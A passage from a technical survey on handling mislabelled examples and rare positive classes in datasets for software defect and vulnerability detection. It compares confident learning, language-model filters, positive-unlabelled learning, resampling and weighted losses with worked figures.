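| SVM | 0.594 → 0.797 | 0.339 → 0.706 | 0.353 → 0.235 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.305 → 0.429 | 0.308 → 0.364 | 0.374 → 0.418 |

The SVM, which is sensitive to noise, gained most at 15% and 30%. At 45% it got worse, because a file's neighbours are then almost as likely to be mislabelled as the file itself.

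CLNI also introduces new errors. With 20% of the labels flipped, it found 83% of the errors in SWT, but only 62% of the labels it marked were wrong. For every 1,000 files, it would correct 166 of the 200 errors and flip about 100 correct labels, leaving 134 errors. F1 may improve by more than we would expect from this reduction, because the remaining errors match the labels of similar files and so harm the classifier less.

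CLNI is risky when positives are rare. In SWT, 44% of the files were defective, but in a dataset where only 3% of the functions are vulnerable, the five nearest neighbours of a correctly labelled vulnerable function may well all be non-vulnerable. CLNI would relabel most of the vulnerable functions as safe unless they form tight clusters.

### Confident learning

Confident learning replaces the neighbours with a model's predictions. The model must not have trained on the example it judges, since it could have memorised the wrong label. The steps are:

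1. Split the data into several parts. For each part, train a model on the others and use it to predict the part left out.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all examples that carry its label. This average is the threshold for a confident prediction.
3. Count how often each given label occurs with each confident prediction.
4. Estimate from these counts how many labels in each class are wrong.
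5. Remove or flip that many labels, starting with those that the model's predictions contradict most.

Suppose a dataset has 100 functions labelled vulnerable and 900 labelled non-vulnerable. The model gives the first group an average probability of 0.60 of being vulnerable, and the second group an average probability of 0.90 of being non-vulnerable. These averages are the thresholds, so a function counts as confidently vulnerable if its probability of being vulnerable is at least 0.60, and as confidently non-vulnerable if its probability of being non-vulnerable is at least 0.90.

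| Given label | Confidently vulnerable | Confidently non-vulnerable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (100) | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Non-vulnerable (900) | 18 | 720 | 162 |

Among the functions labelled vulnerable, 15 of the 70 confident predictions (21%) contradict the label. Applying that rate to all 100 functions with this label gives an estimate of 21 wrong positive labels. Among the other functions, 18 of 738 confident predictions (2.4%) contradict the label, which suggests about 22 vulnerable functions that were not labelled vulnerable.

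Separate thresholds for each class protect rare positives to some extent, because a vulnerable function doesn't need as high a score as a typical non-vulnerable one. The estimates still depend on how well the model distinguishes the classes. If it cannot tell them apart, its confident predictions are no better evidence than the labels.

Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, applied confident learning to 22 releases of Firefox. They knew of many vulnerable files that lacked a positive label at the time of training. Confident learning found 11% of these files, and only 4% of the labels it marked as wrong belonged to them.

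Results for other vulnerability data are more favourable. Nie and colleagues report that two denoising approaches improved vulnerability detectors' performance by an average of 10.4%. The 20.7% drop in F1 that they also found is a worst case, so the average gain doesn't show that denoising recovers half of it. The 10.4% figure alone also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from any change in the test labels.

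Another way to find errors is to estimate how much each training example affects the model's predictions on other examples. *Towards Using Data-Influence Methods to Detect Noisy Samples in Source Code Corpora* (2022) tested this approach on code. According to Wang and colleagues, the approach accurately detected randomly added errors for two models, including CodeBERT, but the experiment did not measure whether removing the errors improved classification.

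### Language models as filters

Statistical filters use only the code and its label, but a language model can also use the commit message and the repair, which often make it clear why a developer changed a function.

*CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) filtered 43,029 changed functions taken from commits that a keyword search had identified as security fixes. First, a rule removed test code by looking for "test" and similar markers in file and function names. Then a language model read each function before and after the change, along with the commit message and the other functions in the commit, and scored the change from 0 (unrelated to a vulnerability) to 4 (clearly a vulnerability fix).

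Before filtering, only 28.7% of a manually checked sample of 487 changes were real vulnerability fixes. The table shows the effect of keeping only changes that reach a given minimum score. The last column is an estimate based on the other figures and the size of the original dataset.

| Minimum score | Functions kept | Correct labels | Real fixes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,518 | 43.1% | about 93% |
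| 2 | 16,277 | 57.7% | about 76% |
| 3 | 8,198 | 90.6% | about 60% |
| 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% | about 50% |

The filter thus produces either a small clean dataset or a large noisy one. The simple rule for test code greatly increased the share of correct labels, which would have been only 76.5% without it at a minimum score of 3.

To test the cleaned data, Li and colleagues trained six models separately on CleanVul and PrimeVul, then tested them on SVEN, which experts had labeled. Half of the test functions were vulnerable, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. CodeBERT reached 64.9% after training on CleanVul and 54.9% after training on PrimeVul, and four of the other five models also did better with CleanVul.

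Both training sets have fairly clean labels, so this comparison is weak evidence about denoising. The programming languages may matter more, since half of SVEN is Python and PrimeVul contains only C and C++. Li and colleagues also report a large improvement in accuracy over the uncleaned version of the same data, which is a more direct comparison.

*MONO* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model more context by including developers' discussions of a change along with the code and the commit message. It left out public vulnerability descriptions, because they often stress the possible damage and led the model to treat ordinary changes as security fixes. The model must decide whether an attacker could have exploited the old code and whether the change prevents this.

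They ran the filter on 20,305 patches from MegaVul, a dataset of C, C++ and Java vulnerabilities. It classified 31% of them as unrelated to security, mostly ordinary bug fixes and new features. Three experts then checked 500 of the decisions without seeing the model's answers. All 350 patches that the model had confidently accepted were security fixes, but so were 19 of the 150 it had rejected. At that rate, the filter would have rejected about 800 real security fixes in the full dataset.

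Gao and colleagues also checked 500 examples from PrimeVul and 500 from the strictest version of CleanVul. Experts confirmed that 107 of the PrimeVul patches and 69 of the CleanVul patches were unrelated to security. By this standard, at least 14% of the labels in the strictest version of CleanVul are wrong, whereas Li and colleagues estimated 3%.

The result for PrimeVul seems to conflict with VulValidate, which confirmed 92% of its positive labels by running the code. Different definitions of a positive label probably explain much of the gap. VulValidate accepts any real defect in the function, and 97 of the 107 rejected PrimeVul patches repaired ordinary bugs or improved features. The stricter standard is better for a team that wants to detect only security flaws.

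### Correcting labels by hand

Manual correction is laborious, but it can overturn conclusions about which methods work. For *Data quality matters*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) reread every report in five datasets for predicting which bug reports describe security problems. They found 749 security reports labeled "not security-related".

Earlier researchers had used tables of security keywords to develop special methods for these datasets. These methods performed much better on the corrected data, but simple text classifiers now clearly outperformed them. The missed positive labels had hidden this, and Wu and colleagues warn that such errors might have misdirected research on the task.

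The comparison used whole datasets before and after correction, so the improvement combines better training with fairer scoring. The ranking on the corrected data is more trustworthy for choosing between methods.

### Training methods that tolerate noise

A team can keep the labels as they are and change how the model learns from them. Neural networks learn by reducing their loss, a measure of how far their predictions are from the labels. Most noise-tolerant methods either adjust the loss or select which examples contribute to it.

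**Loss correction** builds the noise rates into the loss. The training program uses the earlier formula for class-dependent noise to convert the model's probability p into the probability of seeing a positive label,

q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p),

and compares q with the given label. Suppose 40% of the vulnerable functions lack their label (a = 0.4), no positive label is wrong (b = 0), and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a function labelled non-vulnerable. The usual loss is −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.30. With the correction, q is 0.54 and the loss is −ln(1 − 0.54) = 0.78, so a label that may well be wrong has less effect on the model.

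Someone has to estimate a and b first, and the simple version assumes they are the same for every function in a class. The Firefox data violates this assumption. Buffer overflows stayed undiscovered for 209 days on average and missing input checks for 26, so recent code is more likely to lack labels for overflows than for missing input checks. Croft and colleagues therefore focused on methods that try to identify individual wrong labels.

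**Small-loss selection** trains a network on low-loss examples. Networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise individual errors, so examples with wrong labels tend to have a high loss early in training. In Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks the low-loss examples that the other learns from.

Wang and colleagues tested five noise-handling methods of several types on program classification with artificial label errors and a clean test set. The methods clearly improved small networks trained from scratch but helped large pretrained models only slightly, since these already tolerated the errors well. On real noise, including the mined labels in Devign, the methods had trouble finding the mislabelled examples.

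When positives are rare, small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss, can discard correct labels and keep wrong ones. Suppose a half-trained detector gives a vulnerable function a probability of only 0.1 of being vulnerable. The function's loss is −ln(0.1) = 2.30 if it is correctly labeled "vulnerable", but only −ln(0.9) = 0.11 if it is wrongly labeled "non-vulnerable". Croft and colleagues rejected loss-based selection for this reason.

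*When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026), a paper on classifying malware, describes two related methods. Early-learning regularisation, a general-purpose method, adds a term to the loss that discourages the network from memorising wrong labels. Differential training, developed for malware data, compares each example's loss across differently processed versions of the dataset and corrects the labels of examples whose losses look abnormal.

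**Self-paced learning** starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones. In *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure a function's difficulty as, in effect, one minus the probability that the model assigns to its given label. Training begins with the easiest 10% of functions. Before each further pass, the program recalculates every function's difficulty and raises the difficulty limit for inclusion, adding at most another 10% of the data.

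The study compared the same models with and without self-paced learning, using test sets from Big-Vul, Devign and a similar dataset called ReVeal. Although it removed duplicates and contradictory labels, the test labels were still mined.

| Model and dataset | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, Big-Vul | 0.866 → 0.891 | 0.857 → 0.887 |
| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.651 → 0.686 | 0.313 → 0.341 |
| UniXcoder, ReVeal | 0.415 → 0.429 | 0.347 → 0.362 |
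| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.283 → 0.572 | 0.105 → 0.092 |
| CodeT5, Devign | 0.399 → 0.530 | 0.136 → 0.086 |

UniXcoder improved slightly on all three datasets. The large F1 gains of CodeBERT and CodeT5 on Devign are misleading. Both models flagged many more functions, which raises F1 because nearly half of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable. Their MCC fell, and flagging every function would give an F1 of about 0.63, higher than either model reached.

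Cheng and colleagues also had experts check predictions on code from the operating system OpenHarmony. The self-paced model flagged 11 functions, of which 10 were vulnerable, while ordinary UniXcoder flagged 14, of which 12 were. These numbers are too small to show a difference in precision, and the self-paced model found fewer vulnerabilities.

RobustTrainer addresses noisy labels and class imbalance together in software data. It compares each example with a representative of its class and uses the similarity scores to separate probably correct labels from probably wrong ones. Wang and colleagues note that it improved bug report classification and defect prediction. However, its evaluation covered only simple networks and small datasets of hundreds or thousands of examples, so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to large pretrained models.

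**MANTRA** (Zhao, Fard and Wu, 2025) removes suspicious examples during the fine-tuning of a pretrained model. The model first trains on all examples for three to five passes. MANTRA then fits a mixture of bell curves to the losses, which ideally separates a low-loss group of correct labels from a high-loss group of wrong ones. It excludes examples with persistently high losses from the rest of training.

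MANTRA was tested on commits that people had sorted by purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Up to 15% of the training labels were changed at random, and the test labels were left unchanged. The table shows F1 for standard fine-tuning and for MANTRA.

| Model | Standard, no added errors | MANTRA, no added errors | Standard, 15% errors | MANTRA, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 69.4% | 67.9% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
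| CodeT5+ | 68.2% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 67.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 68.8% | 72.0% | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 68.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.7% | 61.1% | 44.8% | 52.3% |

With 15% label errors, MANTRA improved four of the five models by 6 to 10 points and made almost no difference to CodeBERT. Without added errors, it lowered the F1 of three models, with the largest drop for StarCoder2. The test set had only 88 commits, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

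MANTRA also had mixed results on code summarization, where the researchers replaced some training summaries with random words. At 15% noise, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score for overlap with reference summaries from 2.66 to 9.51. It lowered CodeLlama's score at every noise level, including no added noise, where the score fell from 14.82 to 12.35.

In the summary task, the losses of correct and wrong examples separated clearly into two groups for CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and CodeLlama, but much less clearly for StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder. A team considering MANTRA can check whether this holds for its own model by adding a few known errors and plotting the losses.

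### Learning from positive and unlabelled code

In vulnerability data, a positive label is often supported by a reviewed fix, while a negative label may mean only that nobody has found a flaw. Positive-unlabelled learning therefore assumes the positive labels are correct and treats all other examples as unlabelled.

Croft and colleagues spent about 100 hours building the Firefox data to test such methods. Two people checked 443 reported vulnerabilities by hand. They then found 474 cases in which developers had fixed a flaw without a security announcement, and 1,341 in which a file already contained a flaw that became known only after a later release. A model trained at the time would have lacked correct labels for about 80% of all these positives.

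The simplest method corrects the model's output. If every vulnerable file has the same chance c of being labelled vulnerable, and no other file gets that label, the model learns to output q = cp, where p is the true probability that a file is vulnerable. Dividing q by c therefore gives p. To estimate c, the researcher holds out some files labelled vulnerable and averages the model's scores for them.

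Another method looks for reliable negatives:

1. Convert each file into a list of numbers with CodeBERT.
2. Average these numbers over the vulnerable files and, separately, over the unlabelled files.
3. Treat an unlabelled file as a reliable negative if it is closer to the unlabelled average than to the vulnerable one.
4. Either drop the remaining files (one-stage learning) or train a classifier on the positives and reliable negatives to label them (two-stage learning).
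5. Train the detector on the result.

Croft and colleagues trained random forests on one release and tested them two releases later. The table averages the results. Recall is measured over all known vulnerabilities, including those not labeled at the time.

| Training method | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels known at the time | 0.704 | 0.578 | 0.027 |
| Confident learning, suspicious labels removed | 0.717 | 0.534 | 0.030 |
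| Confident learning, suspicious labels flipped | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.030 |
| Scores divided by c | 0.733 | 0.607 | 0.029 |
| One-stage learning | 0.734 | 0.594 | 0.032 |
| Two-stage learning | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.030 |
| Known missing labels added | 0.886 | 0.730 | 0.100 |

Only one-stage and two-stage learning improved AUROC by a statistically significant amount. The recall figures are fairly reliable because people had checked the positives. Precision is probably underestimated, since some apparent false alarms may be vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

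Dividing all scores by the same number, c, doesn't change their order, so it cannot have caused the gain in AUROC. Setting some positives aside or tuning the model differently may have caused it instead.

Two-stage learning worked best even though it was poor at identifying individual errors. Only about 3% of the files that the reliable-negative step marked as suspicious were known missed positives. It also did no better on the types of flaw and parts of the browser where labels were missing most often.

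Adding the known missing labels was far more effective, more than tripling precision to 10% and raising AUROC well above that of two-stage learning. A team training on older releases should therefore first update their labels from later vulnerability reports. Positive-unlabelled learning is more useful for recent releases, which have no later reports yet.

### Good examples that filters discard

Filters can improve a dataset's accuracy by keeping only easy examples. CleanVul's strictest setting probably loses about half of the real fixes, and PrimeVul's rules favour repairs to a single function. Most of the real security fixes that MONO wrongly rejected were subtle, such as repairs for memory leaks or crashes from undefined behaviour.

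In MONO's second stage, language-model agents search the rest of the program for the cause of each vulnerability, and the system discards the case if they have not found it after eight rounds. This removed 1,106 of 5,573 vulnerabilities. In a sample of 100 of the removed cases, 84 had what Gao and colleagues call undecidable patches. Most of these patches fix real problems, but the old code shows no clear sign of a flaw. For example, one patch only caught an exception that could otherwise have made a device restart endlessly.

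It is reasonable to leave such cases out of the training data, because a model might learn a meaningless pattern from them. But removing them from the test data overstates a detector's performance, because the code it will search also contains such cases.

Difficulty and wrong labels are nevertheless related. Cheng and colleagues examined the ten functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul that were hardest for their model. None had an obvious vulnerability, and four were empty destructors. A high loss is therefore a good reason to inspect an example before deciding whether to delete it, especially if it belongs to a rare class.

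A filter can also make the same errors as the model it is meant to help. Suppose 60% of the functions that call a repaired function carry the wrong label "vulnerable", because developers often edit callers during a repair. A model trained on this data learns to predict that label for such functions. Confident learning may then keep the wrong labels and flag the 40% that are correct. Testing on held-out data doesn't help, because the same pattern occurs in every part of the dataset.

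Filters are safer in this respect when they use evidence that the detector does not. A language model that reads the commit message can identify when a developer only updated a caller, which a detector cannot do from the function alone. The filter may still be wrong when the message is vague, or when the detector is a similar language model that makes the same errors.

Checking random samples of the accepted and rejected examples can reveal both problems. In MONO's check, the accepted sample alone would have made the filter look perfect.

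### Choosing a method for a budget and dataset size

The right method depends mainly on how many positive labels there are, because each one may need checking, and on which kind of error is most common.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred positives | Experts check every positive label | About half an hour per function |
| Thousands of positives with runnable code | Rules for test code, then automated attacks on the labelled functions | About 1.67 dollars per label |
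| Tens of thousands of positives or more | Strict rules, then a language-model filter | Model calls for each remaining function |
| Many missed positives in older releases | Labels updated from later reports | Tracing each flaw to earlier versions |
| Many missed positives in recent releases | Two-stage positive-unlabelled learning | Extra training and tuning |
| A small network and mostly random errors | CLNI, confident learning or Co-teaching | A few extra training runs |
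| A large pretrained model and few random errors | Ordinary fine-tuning | None |

Experts would need 250 hours to label 500 functions at half an hour each. Producing 10,000 labels by running the code in tests, as Zhang and Chen did, would cost about $16,700. Their corrected release contains 15,890 distinct functions that the tests confirmed as vulnerable, so a team working with C and C++ code may not need to repeat the work.

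A team with almost no budget should start by removing test code, exact duplicates, and commits that change many functions. It can then use confident learning, a statistical method, to rank the remaining labels and have experts inspect the most suspicious ones by hand. The ranking saves the experts time but doesn't remove any labels automatically, so correct but unusual ones aren't lost that way.

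Even a small budget should cover a few hundred carefully checked examples, kept out of ordinary training, so that a team can test whether denoising improved its model. Some methods can also learn from such a set. Meta-Weight-Net, for example, uses a small, clean and balanced dataset to learn how much weight to give each noisy training example. Wang and colleagues point out that the main obstacle to such methods is obtaining the clean examples, which for vulnerability data include negatives that nobody can fully verify.

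## Training when the class of interest is rare

A model trained on few vulnerable functions and many safe ones usually flags too few functions. Researchers lower the score at which the model flags a function, or give the rare examples more influence during training. Most of these changes help the model find more vulnerable functions but also cause more false alarms, and few make it better at distinguishing the two classes. Giving the rare examples more influence also increases the harm from safe functions mislabeled as vulnerable.

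### Why an ordinary loss favours the majority class

Most neural classifiers learn by minimising the average loss over all training examples. If p is the predicted probability that a function is vulnerable, the usual cross-entropy loss is −ln p for a function labelled vulnerable and −ln(1 − p) for any other. Every function has equal weight in the average, so if 3,000 of 100,000 functions are vulnerable, 97% of the terms in the average come from non-vulnerable functions.

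When 3% of functions belong to the rare class, a model that gives every function a probability of 0.5 has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If it gives every function a probability of 0.03 instead, the loss falls to 0.13, although the model still cannot distinguish one function from another. Learning the class ratio alone therefore removes about four fifths of the initial loss.

Guo and colleagues measured the loss separately for each class. On a dataset of 5,763 functions from the media library FFmpeg, 213 of them vulnerable, CodeBERT's average test loss was below 0.01 for secure functions and 3.77 for vulnerable ones. A loss of 3.77 corresponds to a probability of about 2% for the correct label. The average loss over all test functions was about 0.15, so the model's failure on vulnerable functions was not visible in the overall average.

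A well-trained model can still have low recall when the class of interest is rare. Suppose a function has features that are ten times as common in vulnerable code as in sound code. If 3% of functions are vulnerable, the probability that this one is vulnerable is 10 × 3 / (10 × 3 + 97), or about 24%. An accurate model gives it a score of 0.24 and doesn't flag it at a threshold of 0.5. To reach 0.5, the features would have to be about 32 times as common in vulnerable code.

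### Moving the threshold first

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if a false alarm costs as much as a missed vulnerability. With accurate probabilities, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is

t = C_FA / (C_FA + C_M),

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 20 times as much, the best threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. Teams that don't know these costs can try several thresholds on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training. They can also start from their review capacity and flag, say, the 50 highest-scoring functions each week.

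Moving the decision threshold is the first remedy to try because it needs no retraining and leaves the scores unchanged. It also achieves much of what balancing the training data does. When 3% of examples are vulnerable, balancing multiplies the odds that an example is vulnerable by 97/3, so an ideal model trained on balanced data flags the same functions at a threshold of 0.5 as one trained on the original data does at 0.03. Moving the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks functions, so if vulnerable functions don't score higher than sound ones, the model needs better data or different training.

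Threshold-moving did badly in experiments by Guo and colleagues. For each of two models on nine datasets, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on a validation set and kept the one with "the best performance". In 9 of the 18 cases, F1 on the test set was zero. They attribute this to differences between the validation and test data.

That explanation is doubtful for the larger datasets, which they had split at random. In one of them, 51% of the functions were vulnerable, so a threshold of 0 would have flagged everything and given an F1 of about 0.68. A search for the best F1 should therefore not have ended with an F1 of zero. In three other cases, precision was 93 to 100% and recall only 5 to 6%, which suggests that the search favoured precision. The result is weak evidence against threshold-moving, but it shows that the criterion for choosing the threshold matters. The validation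 set also needs enough positives, and some of these datasets had fewer than 50 in total.

### Dropping, repeating and interpolating examples

**Undersampling** drops negatives at random, usually until the classes are equal in size. In the example, it keeps all 3,000 vulnerable functions and 3,000 of the 97,000 sound ones. Training becomes much faster but leaves out the other 94,000 sound functions.

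**Oversampling** repeats positives instead, so each vulnerable function appears about 32 times. This keeps all the data but adds no new information, and the model may memorise the repeated functions. In *Beyond the Data*, Lekeufack Foulefack, Djifack and Marchetto (2026) tested a compromise that repeats each vulnerable function at most once and then drops sound functions to match. Here, that would leave 6,000 of each.

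**SMOTE** (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) creates new positives between existing ones:

1. Pick a positive example x.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours among the other positives. The usual default is k = 5.
3. Choose one neighbour x′ and a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Add the new positive x + λ(x′ − x).

Suppose one defective file has 200 lines and 10 earlier changes, and a neighbouring defective file has 300 lines and 14 changes. With λ = 0.25, SMOTE adds a synthetic defective file with 225 lines and 11 changes. Many versions also drop some negatives.

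Interpolation works for measurements but not for source code. Guo and colleagues point out that interpolating between two functions would probably produce code that is invalid in both syntax and meaning. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in ReVeal, the detector they present in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*. A neural network first turns each function into a list of numbers, and SMOTE then interpolates between these lists.

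The new points that SMOTE creates have no source code, so nobody can check whether they represent vulnerable functions. In ReVeal, the network that produces the feature vectors is trained on the unbalanced data before SMOTE is applied, so SMOTE can only help the final classifier. Earlier research also found that SMOTE works poorly when examples have many features, as these vectors do.

### Weighting the loss

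Class weighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its class and leaves the data unchanged. A weight of 32 for vulnerable functions has roughly the same effect as repeating each of them 32 times, without the longer training. Guo and colleagues tested two versions of class weighting.

**Mean false error** averages the loss within each class and adds the two averages:

L = (1/N₋) Σ₋ −ln(1 − pᵢ) + (1/N₊) Σ₊ −ln pᵢ

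N₋ and N₊ are the numbers of negatives and positives, and each sum covers one class. Both classes then contribute equally, however rare one of them is.

**Class-balanced loss** uses a milder weight. It assumes that each further example of a class adds less new information, and gives a class with n examples the weight

w = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ).

With the recommended β = 0.9999, a vulnerable function in the example counts 3.9 times as much as a non-vulnerable one, compared with 32 times under mean false error.

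**Focal loss** weights examples by difficulty instead of class. If pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the example's label, the loss is

−(1 − pₜ)^γ ln pₜ,

where γ is usually 2. The table shows its effect on three functions labelled vulnerable.

| Probability given to the label | Ordinary loss | Factor (1 − pₜ)² | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.173 |
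| 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.64 | 1.030 |

Focal loss helps with imbalance because it nearly eliminates the combined loss from easy examples, most of which are negatives. The version in *Beyond the Data* adds a separate weight for each class, while Guo's does not.

### Generating new examples

A safer way to create new code is to change something that doesn't affect the flaw. Guo and colleagues renamed local variables in vulnerable functions, using CodeBERT to propose plausible names. The new functions still compile and keep the original flaw, but they add no new kinds of vulnerability. Other generators insert a flaw into sound code, for example by deleting a bounds check. This produces more variety, but someone must confirm that the change makes the function vulnerable.

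*Dazzle* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial examples and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. It learns from all the positives together, whereas SMOTE uses a few neighbours. On three security datasets, recall was on average about 60% higher in relative terms with Dazzle than with SMOTE. Recall alone is weak evidence of a better detector, since a detector that flags everything has 100% recall. Guo and colleagues also object that the method doesn't ensure that generated code is correct.

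Large language models can write vulnerable functions on request, but Lekeufack Foulefack and colleagues decided against using them because experts would have had to check every generated function.

### Results for defect prediction

The largest comparison covers 101 defect datasets. In 64% of them, fewer than 30% of the modules were defective. In *The Impact of Class Rebalancing Techniques on the Performance and Interpretation*, Tantithamthavorn, Hassan and Matsumoto (2018) trained seven types of classifier on original and rebalanced data. They repeated this 100 times per dataset and always tested on data with the original class ratio.

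Undersampling raised recall by 18 percentage points on average, SMOTE by 10 and oversampling by 7. Precision fell by up to 57 points. Recall rose most where fewer than 20% of the modules were defective, and only slightly where the classes were nearly balanced. Logistic regression gained most and naive Bayes least.

AUROC hardly changed. The change ranged from −4 to +7 points, with the middle half of results between −0.8 and +0.5. We would expect this if resampling mainly shifts the threshold, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds.

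Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tuned SMOTE by trying every k from 1 to 20 on validation data and keeping the best. For random forests, neural networks and two types of boosted trees, the median AUROC was 13 to 20 points higher than with the default k of 5. This is a surprisingly large effect for one setting, given that using SMOTE at all had changed AUROC by at most 7 points, so it is worth confirming the gain on a team's own data before relying on it.

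All the resampling methods changed which measurements appeared most influential. In random forests, 68 to 71% of the measurements in the most influential group after rebalancing were also in that group before. The share was 55 to 62% for logistic regression and only 23 to 34% for neural networks. Tuned SMOTE caused similar shifts. A team that wants to learn why its files are defective should therefore train on the original class ratio.

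### Results for vulnerability detection

Chakraborty and colleagues tested ReVeal with and without rebalancing on two datasets. One contains functions from Chromium and Debian, 9% of them labelled vulnerable, and the other is Devign, with 45% labelled vulnerable. They report median results over 30 random splits.

| Dataset | Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium and Debian | Original | 46.2% | 15.1% | 22.4% |
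| Chromium and Debian | Rebalanced | 30.9% | 60.9% | 41.3% |
| Devign | Original | 58.9% | 64.2% | 61.4% |
| Devign | Rebalanced | 56.9% | 74.6% | 64.4% |

Of every 1,000 Chromium and Debian functions, 92 are vulnerable. The rebalanced model would find about 56 of these instead of 14, but it would also raise about 125 false alarms instead of 16. F1 still improved when the researchers removed every fix that changed more than one function, so tangled commits don't explain the gain. They did not compare rebalancing with lowering the classification threshold, which might have produced a similar increase in both detections and false alarms.

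Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Does data sampling improve deep learning-based vulnerability detection?*, compared sampling methods for four detectors, including ReVeal and LineVul, on Big-Vul, Devign and the ReVeal dataset. They resampled either the source code or the vectors each detector computes from it, and repeated every test on 20 random splits.

Repeating the source code of vulnerable functions worked best overall, ahead of SMOTE, though undersampling gave the highest recall. Resampling source code probably works better than resampling the computed numbers because it affects the whole detector rather than only the last step.

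Yang and colleagues also used explanation tools to check which statements a prediction depended on. Repeating vulnerable functions made detectors rely on the truly vulnerable statements more often, but in at least a third of cases the predictions still depended on other code. Big-Vul and Devign contain many label errors, including in their test data, so part of any improvement may come from reproducing those errors.

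Guo and colleagues compared seven remedies on nine datasets, using CodeBERT and the similar GraphCodeBERT. They posted the study in February 2026, but its references to project websites date from August 2023 and it used PyTorch 1.7.1, from 2020. The experiments therefore probably date from about 2023, and the results apply to small models from that period. The table shows CodeBERT's results on FFmpeg, where 4% of functions are vulnerable, and on QEMU, where 43% are.

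| Remedy | FFmpeg precision | FFmpeg recall | FFmpeg F1 | QEMU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 36.4% | 52.2% | 49.5% |
| Undersampling | 3.2% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 55.1% |
| Oversampling | 76.2% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 54.9% |
| Renamed variables | 65.4% | 51.5% | 57.6% | 41.6% |
| Moved threshold | 100% | 36.4% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Mean false error | 34.3% | 72.7% | 46.6% | 62.3% |
| Class-balanced loss | 38.7% | 72.7% | 50.5% | 63.9% |
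| Focal loss | 90.0% | 54.5% | 67.9% | 17.3% |

No remedy was best on every metric. Focal loss had the best F1 on FFmpeg and nearly the worst on QEMU, where its recall was under 10%. Flagging every QEMU function would give an F1 of about 60%, and only the two class-weighted losses scored higher than that.

Guo and colleagues recommend oversampling for the best F1. Across both models, it came first or tied for first in 6 of the 16 cases where they tried it, while training without any remedy for the imbalance did so in 5 of 18. Many of these differences mean little, because six of the datasets contain only 29 to 213 vulnerable functions. The test set for the messaging program Pidgin had five vulnerable functions, so detecting or missing one of them changed recall by 20 percentage points.

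Undersampling gave the best recall in Yang's study and usually the worst results in Guo's because Guo's data had far fewer vulnerable functions. Big-Vul, which Yang used, has about 10,000, so a balanced subset is still large. Guo's Asterisk dataset has 56, some of them reserved for validation and testing, so the balanced training set had fewer than 100 functions, and neither model found any vulnerabilities in the test set. Shu and colleagues cite a similar rule of thumb, which is to undersample when there are hundreds of positives and oversample when there are only a few dozen.

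None of the remedies adds types of vulnerability that are missing from the training data. Several models missed the same overflow in Pidgin both with and without the remedies, because the training data contained no vulnerability of that type.

*Beyond the Data* reports that combined over- and undersampling raised detectors' MCC by up to 1,000%. A 1,000% increase is possible only from an MCC below about 0.09, so the detector with that gain had learned almost nothing before resampling. Focal loss helped too, but not enough for the detector most sensitive to imbalance. Two general language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters improved when the prompt included three similar training examples, but remained behind the specialised detectors. Both models are small by current standards, so their results are weak evidence about newer ones. On realistic commit data, where positives are much rarer,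 resampling and weighted losses have not produced usable detectors.

### Common mistakes in resampling

**Resampling before splitting the data** puts copies of the same function in both the training and test sets. If each vulnerable function appears 32 times and a random fifth of the data becomes the test set, almost every vulnerable test function also has a copy in the training set. A model can then score well by memorising. Applying SMOTE before the split causes a similar leak, because it creates synthetic examples in each set from examples in the other. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues avoided both problems by setting the test data aside first and rebalancing only the rest. Cross-validation requires doing this separately in every round.

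Resampling the test set changes a model's score even though the model is the same. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has 20% precision when 3% of the test functions are vulnerable, but 89% on a balanced test set. For the same reason, the validation data used to choose a threshold should keep its original class ratio.

**Reading a resampled model's scores as probabilities** greatly overstates the risk. If a model trained on balanced data outputs a score s and the true share of vulnerable functions is π, the corrected probability is

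p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

At a base rate of 3%, a score of 0.5 from a model trained on balanced data corresponds to a probability of 3%, a score of 0.9 to 22%, and a score of 0.97 to 50%. The formula assumes that the scores were accurate for the balanced data. Class weights distort scores in the same way. In the 101 defect datasets, resampling noticeably changed both measures of how well scores matched actual outcomes, but AUROC stayed almost the same.

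### How rare classes magnify label noise

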